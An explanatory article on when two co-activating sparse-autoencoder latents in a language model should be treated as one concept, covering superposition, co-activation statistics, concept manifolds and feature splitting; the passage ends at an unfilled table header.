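# When two co-activating internal features should count as one concept

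## What is an internal feature, and why must anyone decide whether two are the same?

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, its weights, which a training procedure adjusts automatically. Engineers design the procedure but do not write the rules the finished network follows. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to recover those rules by examining the network's internal workings. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into three steps: break the network into parts, describe what each part does, and test the description. The parts are usually *features*, candidate units of the network's internal state. The description is usually a *concept*, something a person can name and apply to many inputs, such as "refusal" or "starts with S".

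Researchers who list the features of a language model often find two that look alike. The pair may be one concept that the method has recorded twice, or two concepts that tend to occur together. How researchers classify the pair affects how many causes they report for a behaviour and which features a safety monitor has to watch.

### Activations, neurons and directions

A language model processes text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. At every layer of the network, each token has a list of numbers, often thousands long. These numbers are the model's activations at that layer, and the next layer computes new ones from them. After the last layer, the model predicts the next token.

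A neuron is a hidden unit built into the architecture, and its activation is one entry in such a list. We can picture the list as a point in a space with one axis per entry. Each neuron is an axis, but the space contains many other directions. A direction is a fixed mixture of neurons, say 0.8 of one and 0.6 of another, and its strength on a token is the sum of their activations, weighted by those numbers. These directions often track something recognisable. In the best-known example, which uses lists of numbers that stand for words, subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a result close to "queen".

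Single neurons can be harder to interpret. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) describe a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) reports that most of a random sample of 50 neurons in Claude 3 Sonnet, an older model, also fired in several unrelated contexts. Neurons may still be suitable units of analysis. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that MLP neurons give as sparse a set of features as the learned alternatives described below.

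The word "feature" has no settled definition. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three: any function of the input, any property that humans can understand, and any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They used the last, while admitting that it is slightly circular. It implies that two candidates are one feature if the large network would give them a single neuron, but nobody can check this because the network is hypothetical. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) define a feature purely geometrically, as a subspace of the internal state, and treat its meaning as a separate empirical question.

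### Superposition

A leading explanation of polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. An *n*-dimensional space has at most *n* mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *nearly* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with *n*. A network can therefore represent far more than *n* features if their directions overlap slightly.

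Elhage and colleagues showed this by training small networks to pass five artificial features through two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network stored only the two most important, each on its own axis. When each feature was inactive 80 per cent of the time, it stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90 per cent, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

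Overlapping features interfere with each other, because a reading taken along one direction picks up some of every overlapping feature that is active at the same moment. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest possible case. Two features, each either 0 or 1, share a single number *x* = *f*₁ − *f*₂. A decoder treats a positive *x* as the first feature and a negative *x* as the second. The reading is exact unless both features are present, in which case *x* is zero and both seem to be absent. When each feature occurs independently with probability *p*, the decoder recovers a share 1 − *p*/(1 − *p*) of each feature's variance. This share is about 0.99 for *p* = 0.01, because the two features seldom occur together.

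Superposition also makes directions harder to compare. Neighbouring features in the pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so their cosine similarity is about 0.31 (1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle). They overlap because five features have to fit into two dimensions, so moderate similarity between two directions is poor evidence that they share a meaning.

### The sparse autoencoder

If features do not line up with neurons, researchers have to find the directions that correspond to them. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large set. Its learned units are called *latents*, and the number of latents is the dictionary size. Bricken and colleagues applied the method to a one-layer language model with 512 neurons, using activations from 8 billion data points and dictionaries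 of 512 to 131,072 latents.

The researcher first runs text through the language model and records the activation list *x* at one layer for each token. The autoencoder then performs two operations on it. In the standard form that Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, set out, with *z* here for the latent activations, they are:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_E\,x + b_E)$$

$$\hat{x} = W_D\,z + b_D$$

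The first equation is the encoder. Each row of *W_E* is the encoder direction of one latent. The encoder measures how strongly *x* points in that direction, adds an offset from *b_E*, and uses the ReLU function to set negative results to zero. This gives one activation per latent, nearly all of them zero. The second equation is the decoder. Each column of *W_D* is the decoder direction of one latent. The decoder multiplies each direction by its latent's activation, then adds the results and a constant offset *b_D* to get the reconstruction *x̂*.

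Training adjusts the two matrices and the two offsets to make the following quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z\rVert_1$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, the sum of all latent activations multiplied by a number λ that the researcher chooses. A larger λ gives fewer active latents and a less accurate reconstruction. The decoder directions have a fixed length because training could otherwise lower the penalty just by shrinking the activations and lengthening the directions to compensate.

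This loss has no term for meaning, or for what the language model does with *x* afterwards. Bricken and colleagues saw the second omission as an advantage, because downstream effects could then serve as an independent check on the latents. But the loss also doesn't determine how many latents should represent a direction. Suppose one latent with activation 4 adds a certain direction to the reconstruction, or "writes" it, in the usual terminology. Replacing it with two latents that each write the same direction with activation 2 leaves both the reconstruction and the penalty unchanged, because 2 + 2 = 4. Some later designs instead cap the number of active latents, and in those the second latent counts toward the limit.

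*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists feature duplication among the known failure modes of sparse autoencoders (SAEs). SAEs also split broad concepts into narrow latents and let a specific latent absorb cases that belong to a general one. Networks themselves also contain near-duplicate neurons, so duplication does not come only from SAEs.

Dictionary size doesn't indicate the number of concepts either, because the researcher sets it in advance. Shi and colleagues cite a dictionary of 16 million latents for GPT-4 and one of 34 million for Claude 3 Sonnet, where about 12 million were live. For this reason, they distinguish a "latent" from a "feature of the model". They also repeat a warning from Gemma Scope's developers, who released a public collection of SAEs, that having 30 million latents would not establish that a model has 30 million features.

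### Changing a feature and measuring the result

Before a language model picks its next token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a *logit*. A standard formula converts these scores into probabilities, so adding 1 to one token's logit multiplies its odds against any other token by about 2.7. Researchers often report a feature's effect as a change in logits because a feature can noticeably raise or lower a token's score without changing which token the model produces.

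*Ablation* removes a feature's contribution. In the simplest version, the researcher sets one latent to zero, rebuilds the activations with the decoder, and runs the rest of the model on the result. Any drop in the logit of "sorry" then measures how much the latent contributed on that input. Some researchers use the latent's average value instead of zero, which disturbs the model less.

In *steering*, the researcher instead adds a multiple of the feature's direction to the internal state and observes what the model writes. This tests something different from ablation. Karvonen and colleagues point out that steering a few important latents can change behaviour even when the concept is spread over many, whereas ablation removes the concept's influence completely only if the researcher has found every latent that carries it.

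### One apology or two?

In an invented example, a customer complains about a late parcel, and a chatbot replies, "I'm sorry about the delay." An analyst who wants to know why the model apologised finds two latents, A and B, both labelled "apology" and both active just before the word "sorry". Ablating either one alone lowers the logit of "sorry" by 0.2, but ablating both lowers it by 2.

If the analyst treats A and B as two causes and ignores any effect below 0.5, neither appears in the report, and the apology seems to come from somewhere else. If the analyst merges them into one unit, "apology" becomes a large cause. The decision also matters for monitoring, because an alarm attached only to A misses every apology on which only B fires.

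Merging can mislead too. Perhaps A fires when the model is about to apologise, and B fires whenever anyone's apology comes up, including in a customer's complaint such as "I don't want another apology". Someone who saw the merged unit fire then couldn't tell whether the model was about to apologise or the customer was complaining.

The shared label does not help much in deciding whether two features are the same. A language model typically writes such labels after seeing passages on which the latent fires, and the label is then tested on whether it predicts firing on other passages. Neither step tests how the latent affects the model's output. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026), three features at different layers had the identical description "references to coffee", yet they fired differently on a text about coffee and changed the model's output differently under steering.

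### Four meanings of "the same"

The analyst's question is hard to answer partly because "the same" can mean at least four things.

Two features may *fire on the same inputs*. A researcher can check this by correlating their activations over a large body of text, without altering the model. But such agreement doesn't establish that the features are the same, and philosophers have long had a counterexample. Quine (1951) observed in *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* that "creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" perhaps have the same extension, that is, apply to the same set of things, but differ in meaning. A survey of animals might never find one organ without the other. Removing each organ would show the difference, because blood stops moving without a heart, while waste accumulates in it without kidneys.

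The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Properties* (1999) therefore rejects shared extension as a test of whether two properties are identical, and adds that even being spherical and weighing two kilos could share an extension by accident. Such accidents are common in text collections. If every apology in an archive of customer-service replies comes with an offer of a refund, a latent for apologies and a latent for refunds will fire on the same replies. One remedy in philosophy is to consider possible cases as well as actual ones, such as a creature with a heart and no kidneys. An interpretability researcher can create such a case by writing an apology that offers no refund.

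Quine also insisted on "no entity without identity", meaning that we shouldn't accept that a kind of thing exists without a rule for telling when two of them are the same. Latents meet this requirement trivially because each has its own number in the dictionary, but concepts have no such numbering.

Two features may also *write the same direction*, which can be checked by taking the cosine similarity of their decoder directions. The encoder and decoder are separate matrices, so two latents can write the same direction while firing in quite different contexts. If their directions are exactly equal at the same layer, later layers receive only the summed contribution, which is the same whichever latent it came from. If the directions are only close, the difference between them may still affect some later computation.

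A researcher has to intervene to find out whether two features *have the same effect when changed*. Joshi and colleagues use refusal to show what each kind of evidence supports. If activations at one layer predict that a model will refuse a request, refusal is decodable from that layer. If altering them changes the refusal rate, the intervention works under the conditions tested. Neither result shows that the researcher has found *the* refusal mechanism. By the same reasoning, two features with equal effects on one set of prompts, at one strength and by one measure, may have unequal effects when any of these conditions changes.

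Last, two features may be *used in the same way by later computation*. This requires the same intermediate steps as well as the same effect on the output. Latents A and B might raise the logit of "sorry" by equal amounts, A through components that respond to the customer's tone and B through components that respond to the company being at fault. A polite complaint about a serious error would then separate them. The closest view in philosophy is that two properties are identical if they have the same causal role. On that view, having a temperature of 300 kelvin and having a certain average molecular energy can be one property, although the two phrases differ in meaning. Similarly, two latents with different labels could have the same causal role.

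Two latents can be the same in one of these four senses and different in another. The apology and refund latents may fire on all the same replies but write in almost perpendicular directions. Other latents may write in nearly the same direction but never be active on the same token.

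## Does firing together make two features one concept?

To find out whether two features fire on the same inputs, researchers count how often both are active in a large body of text. They then convert the counts into a score using one of several formulas, and which pairs get grouped together depends on the formula.

### Measures of co-activation

The Pearson correlation uses the strength of each activation. If features A and B have activations *aₜ* and *bₜ* on token *t*, with averages *ā* and *b̄*, it is:

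$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)(b_t-\bar b)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t-\bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (b_t-\bar b)^2}}$$

The result is 1 when the two strengths rise and fall in exact proportion, 0 when they have no linear relationship, and negative when one tends to be strong where the other is weak.

The other common measures ignore strength. They need only the number of tokens *N*, the numbers on which A and B fire, *n_A* and *n_B*, and the number on which both fire, *n_AB*. The phi coefficient is the Pearson correlation after the researcher has replaced every activation with 1 if the feature fires and 0 if it does not:

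$$\phi = \frac{N\,n_{AB} - n_A n_B}{\sqrt{n_A\,n_B\,(N-n_A)(N-n_B)}}$$

Its numerator is zero when A and B overlap exactly as often as two independent features would. Jaccard overlap divides the tokens on which both features fire by the tokens on which at least one does:

$$J = \frac{n_{AB}}{n_A+n_B-n_{AB}}$$

The conditional probability P(B | A) = *n_AB* / *n_A* is the share of A's tokens on which B also fires, and P(A | B) = *n_AB* / *n_B* is the share of B's tokens on which A also fires.

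Normalised mutual information starts from *I*(A;B), the number of bits that knowing whether one feature fires gives about whether the other does. A usual way to bring this onto a scale from 0 to 1 is to divide by the geometric mean of the two entropies, which measure the uncertainty about each feature on its own:

$$\mathrm{NMI} = \frac{I(A;B)}{\sqrt{H(A)\,H(B)}}$$

This score has no sign. Two features that exactly exclude each other, so that one fires whenever the other does not, also score 1.

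Suppose a researcher records three latents, A, B and C, over 10,000 tokens of customer-service text. A and B are both labeled "apology". A fires on 200 tokens, B fires on 180, and they fire together on 150. C responds only to apologies for late deliveries. It fires on 20 tokens, and A fires on all 20.

| | A and B | A and C |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens on which both fire | 150 | 20 |
| Number expected if independent | 3.6 | 0.4 |
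| Jaccard overlap | 0.65 | 0.10 |
| Phi coefficient | 0.79 | 0.31 |
| Normalised mutual information | 0.62 | 0.21 |
| Share of A's tokens on which the other fires | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| Share of the other's tokens on which A fires | 0.83 | 1.00 |

Jaccard, phi and normalised mutual information are symmetric, meaning that swapping the two features leaves the score unchanged. All three score A and C far lower than A and B, even though C never fires without A and B fires without A on 30 tokens. A is a general feature and C is a special case of it, so they are parent and child, and their scores are low mainly because the child is rare. A feature that fires on 20 tokens cannot have a phi above 0.31 with one that fires on 200, so C's phi with A is already as high as it can be.

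Lowering the threshold doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a fourth latent, D, fires on 200 tokens and shares 36 of them with A. Its Jaccard overlap with A is 36/364, or about 0.10, the same as C's, even though D usually fires without A. The two conditional probabilities distinguish these cases. Two high values suggest near-duplicates, one high and one low suggest parent and child, and two low suggest partial overlap.

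A high conditional probability doesn't always show that two features are related. If a latent fires on 99 per cent of all tokens, it will fire on about 99 per cent of C's tokens even if it has nothing to do with deliveries. One feature's tokens can also all fall within another's just because of the text sampled. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) treat a concept as the set of examples it applies to, and order the sets a dictionary can pick out by containment. They warn that the resulting hierarchy reflects the learned activation regions and may not match the hierarchy of human meanings.

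### What counts as firing, and what counts as together

All these counts depend partly on how strong an activation must be to be included. In a 2024 project on latents that occur together, Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom ignored activations below 1.5 in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, to reduce noise. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) uses the median positive activation across the whole dictionary as its threshold.

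The other choice is the window. Clarke and colleagues required both latents to fire on the same token. Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, required only that both fire somewhere in the same block of 256 tokens. A wide window finds features that belong to the same kind of document, but it also inflates some scores. If two unrelated latents each fire at random on 2 per cent of tokens, each will fire at least once in about 99.4 per cent of 256-token blocks, so their Jaccard overlap across blocks is about 0.99. Their phi coefficient is still zero because it subtracts the overlap that chance would produce. Real latents fire in bursts, so the effect is usually smaller, but a Jaccard score is still hard to interpret without the window and the firing rates.

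### Clusters of co-firing latents

A dictionary of 16,000 latents contains about 128 million pairs, too many to inspect, so researchers group latents that score highly with one another and interpret the groups.

In an early study, Li and colleagues grouped about 16,000 latents from one layer of Gemma-2-2b, a small open model from Google, by co-firing across 50,000 documents. With two groups, one contained latents active on code and mathematics and the other contained latents active on English prose. Adding a third group mostly split the prose into short messages and dialogue versus long scientific papers. They called the groups "lobes", after the lobes of the brain, because latents that fired in the same documents also tended to have similar decoder directions. The agreement between groups built from co-firing and groups built from direction was 954 standard deviations above chance. Of five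 co-firing measures, phi agreed best with the directions. Co-firing and direction are therefore related across the dictionary as a whole, but a lobe holds thousands of latents, linked by the type of document they fire in.

Finer groups can be useful for prediction. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) tried to predict, before training, what a language model would learn from a dataset of preferred and rejected responses. Single latents were often too narrow for this, since an SAE may divide one behaviour among several. They therefore clustered latents whose activity varied together across the dataset, and predicted which clusters would become more or less active after training. Predictions based on clusters of response features accounted for 90 per cent of the variation in the observed changes, and for 58 per cent when they also tied each prediction to a kind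 of prompt.

Clusters can support good predictions even when a single cluster contains several concepts. One of the clusters covers texts about Judaism and Christianity, including scripture, doctrine, worship and religious practice. A person can name each of these separately, but they share a cluster because the same texts discuss them.

The number of clusters also depends heavily on the threshold for linking latents. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving*, Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues (2026) trained an SAE on a model that plans a car's path from a camera image, the car's recent motion and a route instruction (straight, left or right). They discarded latents that fired on fewer than 0.5 per cent or more than 50 per cent of scenes, leaving 258 of 384. They then linked any two latents whose phi coefficient across 106,360 scenes reached a threshold, and treated each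 connected group of three or more as a cluster.

| Threshold | Clusters | Latents in each |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 1 | 238 |
| 0.35 | 4 | 64, 36, 34, 27 |
| 0.40 | 6 | 43, 29, 27, 23, 3, 3 |

The single cluster at 0.20 arises partly because links form chains. Suppose latents A, B and C each fire on 200 of 10,000 tokens. B shares 100 tokens with A and 100 with C, but A and C never fire together. The phi coefficient is 0.49 for A and B and for B and C, but −0.02 for A and C. All three would still fall in one cluster, even at the strictest threshold in the table.

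Gagvani and colleagues chose a threshold of 0.35 and have good evidence that the four clusters are not an artefact of that choice. All four remain at 0.40, with most of their members. A different method that needs no threshold put 94.3 per cent of the latents in the same groups. Assigning each scene to its most active cluster also recovered the route instruction with 98.3 per cent accuracy, though the clusters were built without using the instruction.

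Stable clusters may still combine several concepts. The four clusters correspond to slow straight driving, fast straight driving, slow left turns and slow right turns. These are common driving situations, and each involves more than one concept. Cars usually slow down to turn, so "slow" and "left" often occur together, but they are separate concepts that a person can apply to many scenes.

Clarke and colleagues used Jaccard overlap and raised the cutoff until the largest group had no more than 200 latents. This limit keeps the groups manageable but has no connection with what the latents mean. Most latents ended up alone. They also compared dictionaries of 768 to 49,152 latents trained on the same layer of GPT-2 Small, and found that co-firing per token and group size both fell as the dictionary grew. Since the model and layer stayed the same, some of the co-firing in the small dictionaries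 must come from the SAE.

### Other reasons for firing together

Clarke and colleagues also found latents within the groups that fire together because they combine. One group in Gemma-2-2b fires on the word "of" in phrases about quantity, and includes a latent for "some of" and another for "all of". Both fire on "most of" and "many of", and their relative strength tracks the amount. When the "some of" latent is stronger, the phrase tends to be like "many of", and when the "all of" latent is stronger, it tends to be like "almost all of". Merging the two latents would discard that information. The phi coefficient and Jaccard overlap would also discard it, because they use only whether each latent is on, and both are on in either case.

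Another group contains latents for different uses of "how", as in "how are you?" and "how difficult this is". One latent dominates on clear examples, but several fire at once on ambiguous ones, such as "how I train you". Clarke and colleagues suggest that this may represent uncertainty about which use is meant. If so, the latents fire together because they stand for competing meanings.

Co-firing can also change when the same object is described in different words. In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) built 200 sequences of prompts in which a noun gains up to five adjectives, so that "shovel" might become "yellow shovel", and recorded which latents fired on the noun each time. Typically, 20 to 60 per cent of the latents active on the bare noun switched off when they added adjectives, and the share rose as they added more. If every latent stood for one property,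 the yellow shovel should have kept the shovel latents and added some for yellow.

Some of this loss may be less drastic than it appears, because a latent just below the firing threshold counts as absent even if the model still carries much of the information. In the middle layers of Gemma 3 270M, about 60 per cent of the lost latents had been active at an earlier layer, and most of those had fallen to around zero on the noun itself without being strongly suppressed. The loss still means that an overlap score between two latents applies only to the phrasings in the sample. If two latents fire together on every bare "shovel", one or both may stop firing on "yellow shovel", and a sample of bare nouns cannot show which.

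### Two coordinates of one concept

Two features that fire together may be one concept recorded twice, or two concepts that occur together. They may also be coordinates of a single concept, the way a point on a map has a distance north and a distance east. Neither coordinate duplicates the other, but a person might not want to count them as two concepts.

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) give a precise version of this idea in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. They let a feature **f** assign several numbers to an input instead of one, and ask whether it can be split into simpler features. Their test allows any rotation and shift of the axes, then divides the coordinates into two groups, **a** and **b**. The feature is *reducible* if some choice of axes satisfies either of two conditions.

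The first is separability. The two groups are statistically independent, so knowing **a** gives no information about **b**:

$$p(\mathbf a,\mathbf b)=p(\mathbf a)\,p(\mathbf b)$$

The second condition is that the feature is a mixture, which means the inputs fall into two separate populations and **b** is always zero in one of them, so that population needs fewer dimensions. A feature is *irreducible* if no choice of axes meets either condition.

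Real activations rarely satisfy such conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues measure how close they come. The separability index is the smallest mutual information between **a** and **b** over all rotations:

$$S(\mathbf f)=\min I(\mathbf a;\mathbf b)$$

A low value means that the feature nearly splits into independent parts. For the mixture test, they look for the direction **v** and offset *c* that bring as many inputs as possible close to zero:

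$$M_\epsilon(\mathbf f)=\max_{\mathbf v,c}\;P\!\left(|\mathbf v\cdot\mathbf f+c|<\epsilon\sqrt{E[(\mathbf v\cdot\mathbf f+c)^2]}\right)$$

In two dimensions, this means placing a narrow straight band over the cloud of points so that it covers as many of them as possible. A high value means that the feature is nearly a mixture.

Their example of a separable feature is the latitude and longitude of place names, which reduces to two one-dimensional features if the two vary independently. Their example of a mixture is dog breed, with one axis per breed. If ten breeds are equally common, the poodle axis is zero for nine dogs in ten.

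By contrast, Engels and colleagues found the days of the week arranged in order around a circle in GPT-2 and in Mistral 7B, an open model. In an idealised circle of seven equally common, evenly spaced points, a day's horizontal position leaves at most two possible vertical positions. Under any rotation, one coordinate gives at least 1.95 of a possible 2.81 bits of information about the other, and a narrow band (ε = 0.1) covers at most two of the seven points. The idealised circle therefore fails both tests for reducibility by a wide margin. The real points were noisier but still scored as harder to reduce than typical groups of latents. Engels and colleagues also found that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use such circles to work out which day falls a given number of days after another.

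Two features can be reducible and still form one concept. Latitude and longitude are reducible, yet "location" is a concept a person can name and apply to many inputs. A latent for "north" and a latent for "east" would fire on all the same place names, giving a phi coefficient of 1, while their strengths on those names could be unrelated. The result of a reducibility test also depends on the sample, because the test measures how values are distributed in the data. If the texts mention only ports around the coast of an island, the same two coordinates trace out a ring, and no rotation makes them independent, even though the network can be the same.

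### When latents tile a curve

An SAE rarely represents the circle of days of the week with two latents, one for each coordinate. Both would have to be active for nearly every day, which would increase the sparsity penalty. Using one latent per day, each pointing to a different part of the circle, keeps the penalty lower. Those latents hardly ever fire together, so a co-firing test yields seven unrelated features and misses the circle that connects them.

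Clarke and colleagues found a group of latents in the first layer of GPT-2 Small that has both kinds of structure. Seven of the latents each respond to one day of the week. The eighth fires alongside the latent for any day when the token has no space before it, so it separates "Friday" at the start of a string from "Friday" after a space. On its own, the eighth looks like a second Tuesday latent, because it fires mainly on "Tuesday". An analyst who compared only those two latents would have had good reason to merge them, but would have lost the marker for spacing on every other day.

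Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, studied the problem for a wider range of concepts. A manifold is a curved line or surface along which a concept varies smoothly. They found manifolds in Llama 3.1 8B for age, temperature, colour and the days of the week, and described three ways an SAE can represent one. A small fixed set of latents can span the whole manifold and fire together. Separate latents can each cover a patch and exclude one another. Many partly redundant latents can also cover overlapping patches, which mixes the two patterns. The SAEs they trained mostly represented manifolds in this third way. Among the latents for calendar years, some responded to the final digit, firing once every ten years, while others responded to the decade. A year such as 1984 can then activate a latent for the 1980s and a latent for years ending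 in 4, which together locate one point on the line of years.

Since latents on one shape may fire together or avoid each other, Bhalla and colleagues looked for strong dependence in either direction. They fitted an Ising model, which physicists devised for magnets. Each latent *i* has a state *sᵢ* of +1 if it is active and −1 if not, and the probability of a whole pattern is:

$$p(s)\propto \exp\Big(\sum_{i<j}J_{ij}s_is_j+\sum_i h_is_i\Big)$$

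The terms *hᵢ* account for how often each latent fires. Each coupling *J_ij* measures the direct dependence between two latents after controlling for the others. If an umbrella latent and a puddle latent fire together only because each fires with a rain latent, their coupling is zero even though their correlation is high.

They compared the couplings with four other measures on nine latents, three each for colours, days and temperature. The couplings and conditional co-activation separated the three concepts most clearly, while Pearson correlation and the cosine similarity of decoder directions failed to separate them. Li and colleagues found that phi worked best, but they scored each measure by its agreement with decoder directions, which were a poor guide here to which latents belonged together. Nine hand-picked latents are also a small test. Bhalla and colleagues call grouping latents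 after training a workaround, because latents that respond to several things blur the pattern.

### Concepts that always occur together

A coupling in an Ising model excludes indirect dependence between two latents, but it still includes any direct association between their concepts in the text. If every apology in an archive comes with a refund, the coupling between an apology latent and a refund latent will be very large, just as it would be for two latents for the same concept. More data from the same archive wouldn't distinguish these cases.

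Let the model represent apologies along direction *v*₁ and refunds along direction *v*₂. Suppose both are present on exactly the same tokens, and the refund is always *c* times as strong. If the apology has strength *hₜ* on token *t*, and *rₜ* is everything else in the model's state, then:

$$x_t=r_t+h_tv_1+c\,h_tv_2=r_t+h_t(v_1+c\,v_2)$$

The middle expression has two features, and the last has one, with the combined direction *v*₁ + *c v*₂. The two expressions are equal on every token, so no method that uses only these activations can determine which is correct. Even if we knew there were two features, such a method could not recover their directions, because adding any vector *u* to *v*₁ and subtracting *u*/*c* from *v*₂ leaves the total unchanged.

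An SAE's loss still determines whether it represents the two features with one latent or two. If *v*₁ and *v*₂ have length 1, are perpendicular and are equally strong, two separate latents add 2*h* to the sparsity penalty, while one combined latent adds about 1.41*h*. Merging the concepts therefore reduces the penalty, whether or not later parts of the network treat them separately.

The calculation assumes that the two strengths keep a fixed ratio. If they vary separately, the activations spread over a plane, which shows that two numbers are involved. Finding the right two axes in that plane takes a further assumption, such as that the strengths are independent. Even that is not always enough because, as Engels and colleagues point out, any Gaussian (bell-shaped) cloud can be rotated until its coordinates are independent.

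Features can become hard to recover well before they overlap perfectly. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2025) proves that the features behind a set of activations are recoverable under several conditions. One is that features rarely co-occur. Of the data points where one feature is present, the share where any given other feature is also present must be far below 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of features. In a simulation with 256 features, the limit was 1/16, or about 0.06, and the share of features that the paper's method recovered fell sharply as co-occurrence approached it. Related concepts in ordinary text will often exceed the limit. In the customer-service example, A and B reach 0.83, and C and A reach 1. Above the limit, the theorem no longer guarantees recovery, though recovery may still be possible.

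The dictionary may fail to distinguish two concepts even when a person reading the text could. In the framework of Zhang and colleagues, one can look for the smallest set of examples that contains a concept and that the available latents can pick out. If A is the only latent that fires on every emailed apology and also the only one that fires on every telephoned apology, that set is the same for both concepts, namely the 200 tokens on which A fires. The latents therefore cannot distinguish the two concepts.

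To separate apologies from refunds, the researcher needs some text with apologies but no refunds, and some with refunds but no apologies. A latent that fires only on the apology text tracks apologies, and one that fires only on the refund text tracks refunds. A latent that fires on both responds to either one, or to something they have in common. A latent that fires on neither may require an apology and a refund together.

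The researcher should analyze these cases separately from the old counts. Suppose two latents each fire on the same 200 of 10,000 tokens, and the researcher adds 50 apologies without refunds and 50 refunds without apologies. One latent fires on all 50 of the first kind and none of the second, and the other does the opposite, so they never fire together on the new text. Yet over all 10,100 tokens their phi coefficient is 0.79 and their Jaccard overlap is 0.67, almost the same as for A and B, the two apology latents that looked like near-duplicates.

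Gagvani and colleagues created such cases for their driving model by recombining its inputs. On the road, a left-turn instruction usually comes with a junction in view and a car that is slowing down. They ran each of 9,000 camera images with all three route instructions and two motion histories, stopped and moving steadily. Because every image appeared in all six combinations, they could separate the effects of each input on the latents. The image alone accounted for 14.3 per cent of the variation in the latents, the instruction for 26.1 per cent and the motion for 24.0 per cent. Combinations of inputs accounted for the rest.

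They also edited images, for instance turning a green traffic light red while keeping the instruction and the motion fixed. In one scene, a small set of latents changed markedly and the planned path went from driving on to a full stop. Such edits can introduce new associations. One edit that added a stop sign also warped the scene and deleted some parked cars, so a latent that responded to the edit might have been responding to the missing cars.

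New data can separate two concepts only if the model represents them separately. If apologies often appeared without refunds in the model's training data, training would have favoured separate representations, and a researcher whose archive lacks such cases can write them. If apologies and refunds always appeared together in training, the model may have only one feature for both. Its response to an apology without a refund would then show how that one feature generalises. It would be correct to count one feature in the model, even though a person would recognise two concepts in the text.

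## Why do sparse autoencoders split, absorb and blend concepts?

The number of latents that represent a concept depends on the SAE as well as on the language model. In feature splitting, several narrow latents replace a broad one. In feature absorption, a general latent fails to fire on some of its cases because a more specific latent covers them. In feature hedging, a single latent mixes in parts of other, correlated features. All three lower the training loss, but they require different decisions about merging.

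### Splitting

The best-known case of splitting comes from *Scaling Monosemanticity*, which compared three dictionaries for the same layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* reports that the smallest dictionary had one latent for San Francisco, the next had two, and the largest had eleven. The language model was the same each time, so the increase came from the dictionaries.

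Many latents in the larger dictionaries were dead, meaning they never fired in a sample of 10 million tokens. About 2 per cent were dead in the smallest dictionary, 35 per cent in the middle one and 65 per cent in the largest. That leaves roughly 1.0, 2.7 and 11.7 million live latents, so each dictionary had between 0.7 and 1 San Francisco latent per million live ones. One city is too little evidence for a general rule, but the figures fit the view that the number of latents for a concept reflects the dictionary's capacity.

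Splitting lowers the loss because a narrow latent fits its cases more closely. Suppose the model's state on a token about San Francisco is the sum of two perpendicular directions of length 1, *p* for the city and another for the topic, which is either bridges (*b*) or restaurants (*r*). A dictionary with room for only one latent might write *p* and miss the topic. A larger dictionary could add a latent for *b* and one for *r*, but every token would then have two active latents. Latents for *p* + *b* and *p* + *r* would reconstruct the state just as well with only one active, so the sparsity penalty would be lower, as it was for the combined latent for apologies and refunds. The general city latent then has no use, though a broad latent can return in very large dictionaries.

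The two narrow latents would fire on the same token only if it concerned both topics. Their directions would have a cosine similarity of 0.5. Comparing directions would therefore reveal a connection that a co-firing test would miss.

Some splits are easy to handle. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) describes two latents in an SAE for Gemma-2-2b, one that fires on tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and one that fires on tokens starting with a capital "L". An analyst can treat the pair as "starts with L" when studying spelling and keep them apart when studying capitalization.

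To detect such splits, they trained a simple classifier to recognise a first letter from the single most useful latent, then from the best two, and so on. They scored each classifier by F1, which combines precision (the share of its positive answers that are correct) with recall (the share of true cases it finds). A latent counts as part of the split if adding it raises F1 by more than 0.03. For "L", the second latent raised F1 by about 0.08, and each later one raised it by less than 0.01. This rule can be used to regroup latents, but a person has to name the concept first.

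### Five latents for coffee

The parts of a split do not always match concepts that a person can name. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* examined five latents with coffee in their labels, all from one dictionary of about 32,000 latents for layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B. For each latent, the researchers chose ten terms that fitted its label especially well, such as "Urban roast bar" for the latent about cafés and "Pinot Noir" for the one about wine and coffee. They recorded how strongly each latent fired on all fifty terms, rescaled the results and added them up.

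| Terms chosen to fit the label | Score of the latent with that label | Highest score of any latent |
|---|---|---|
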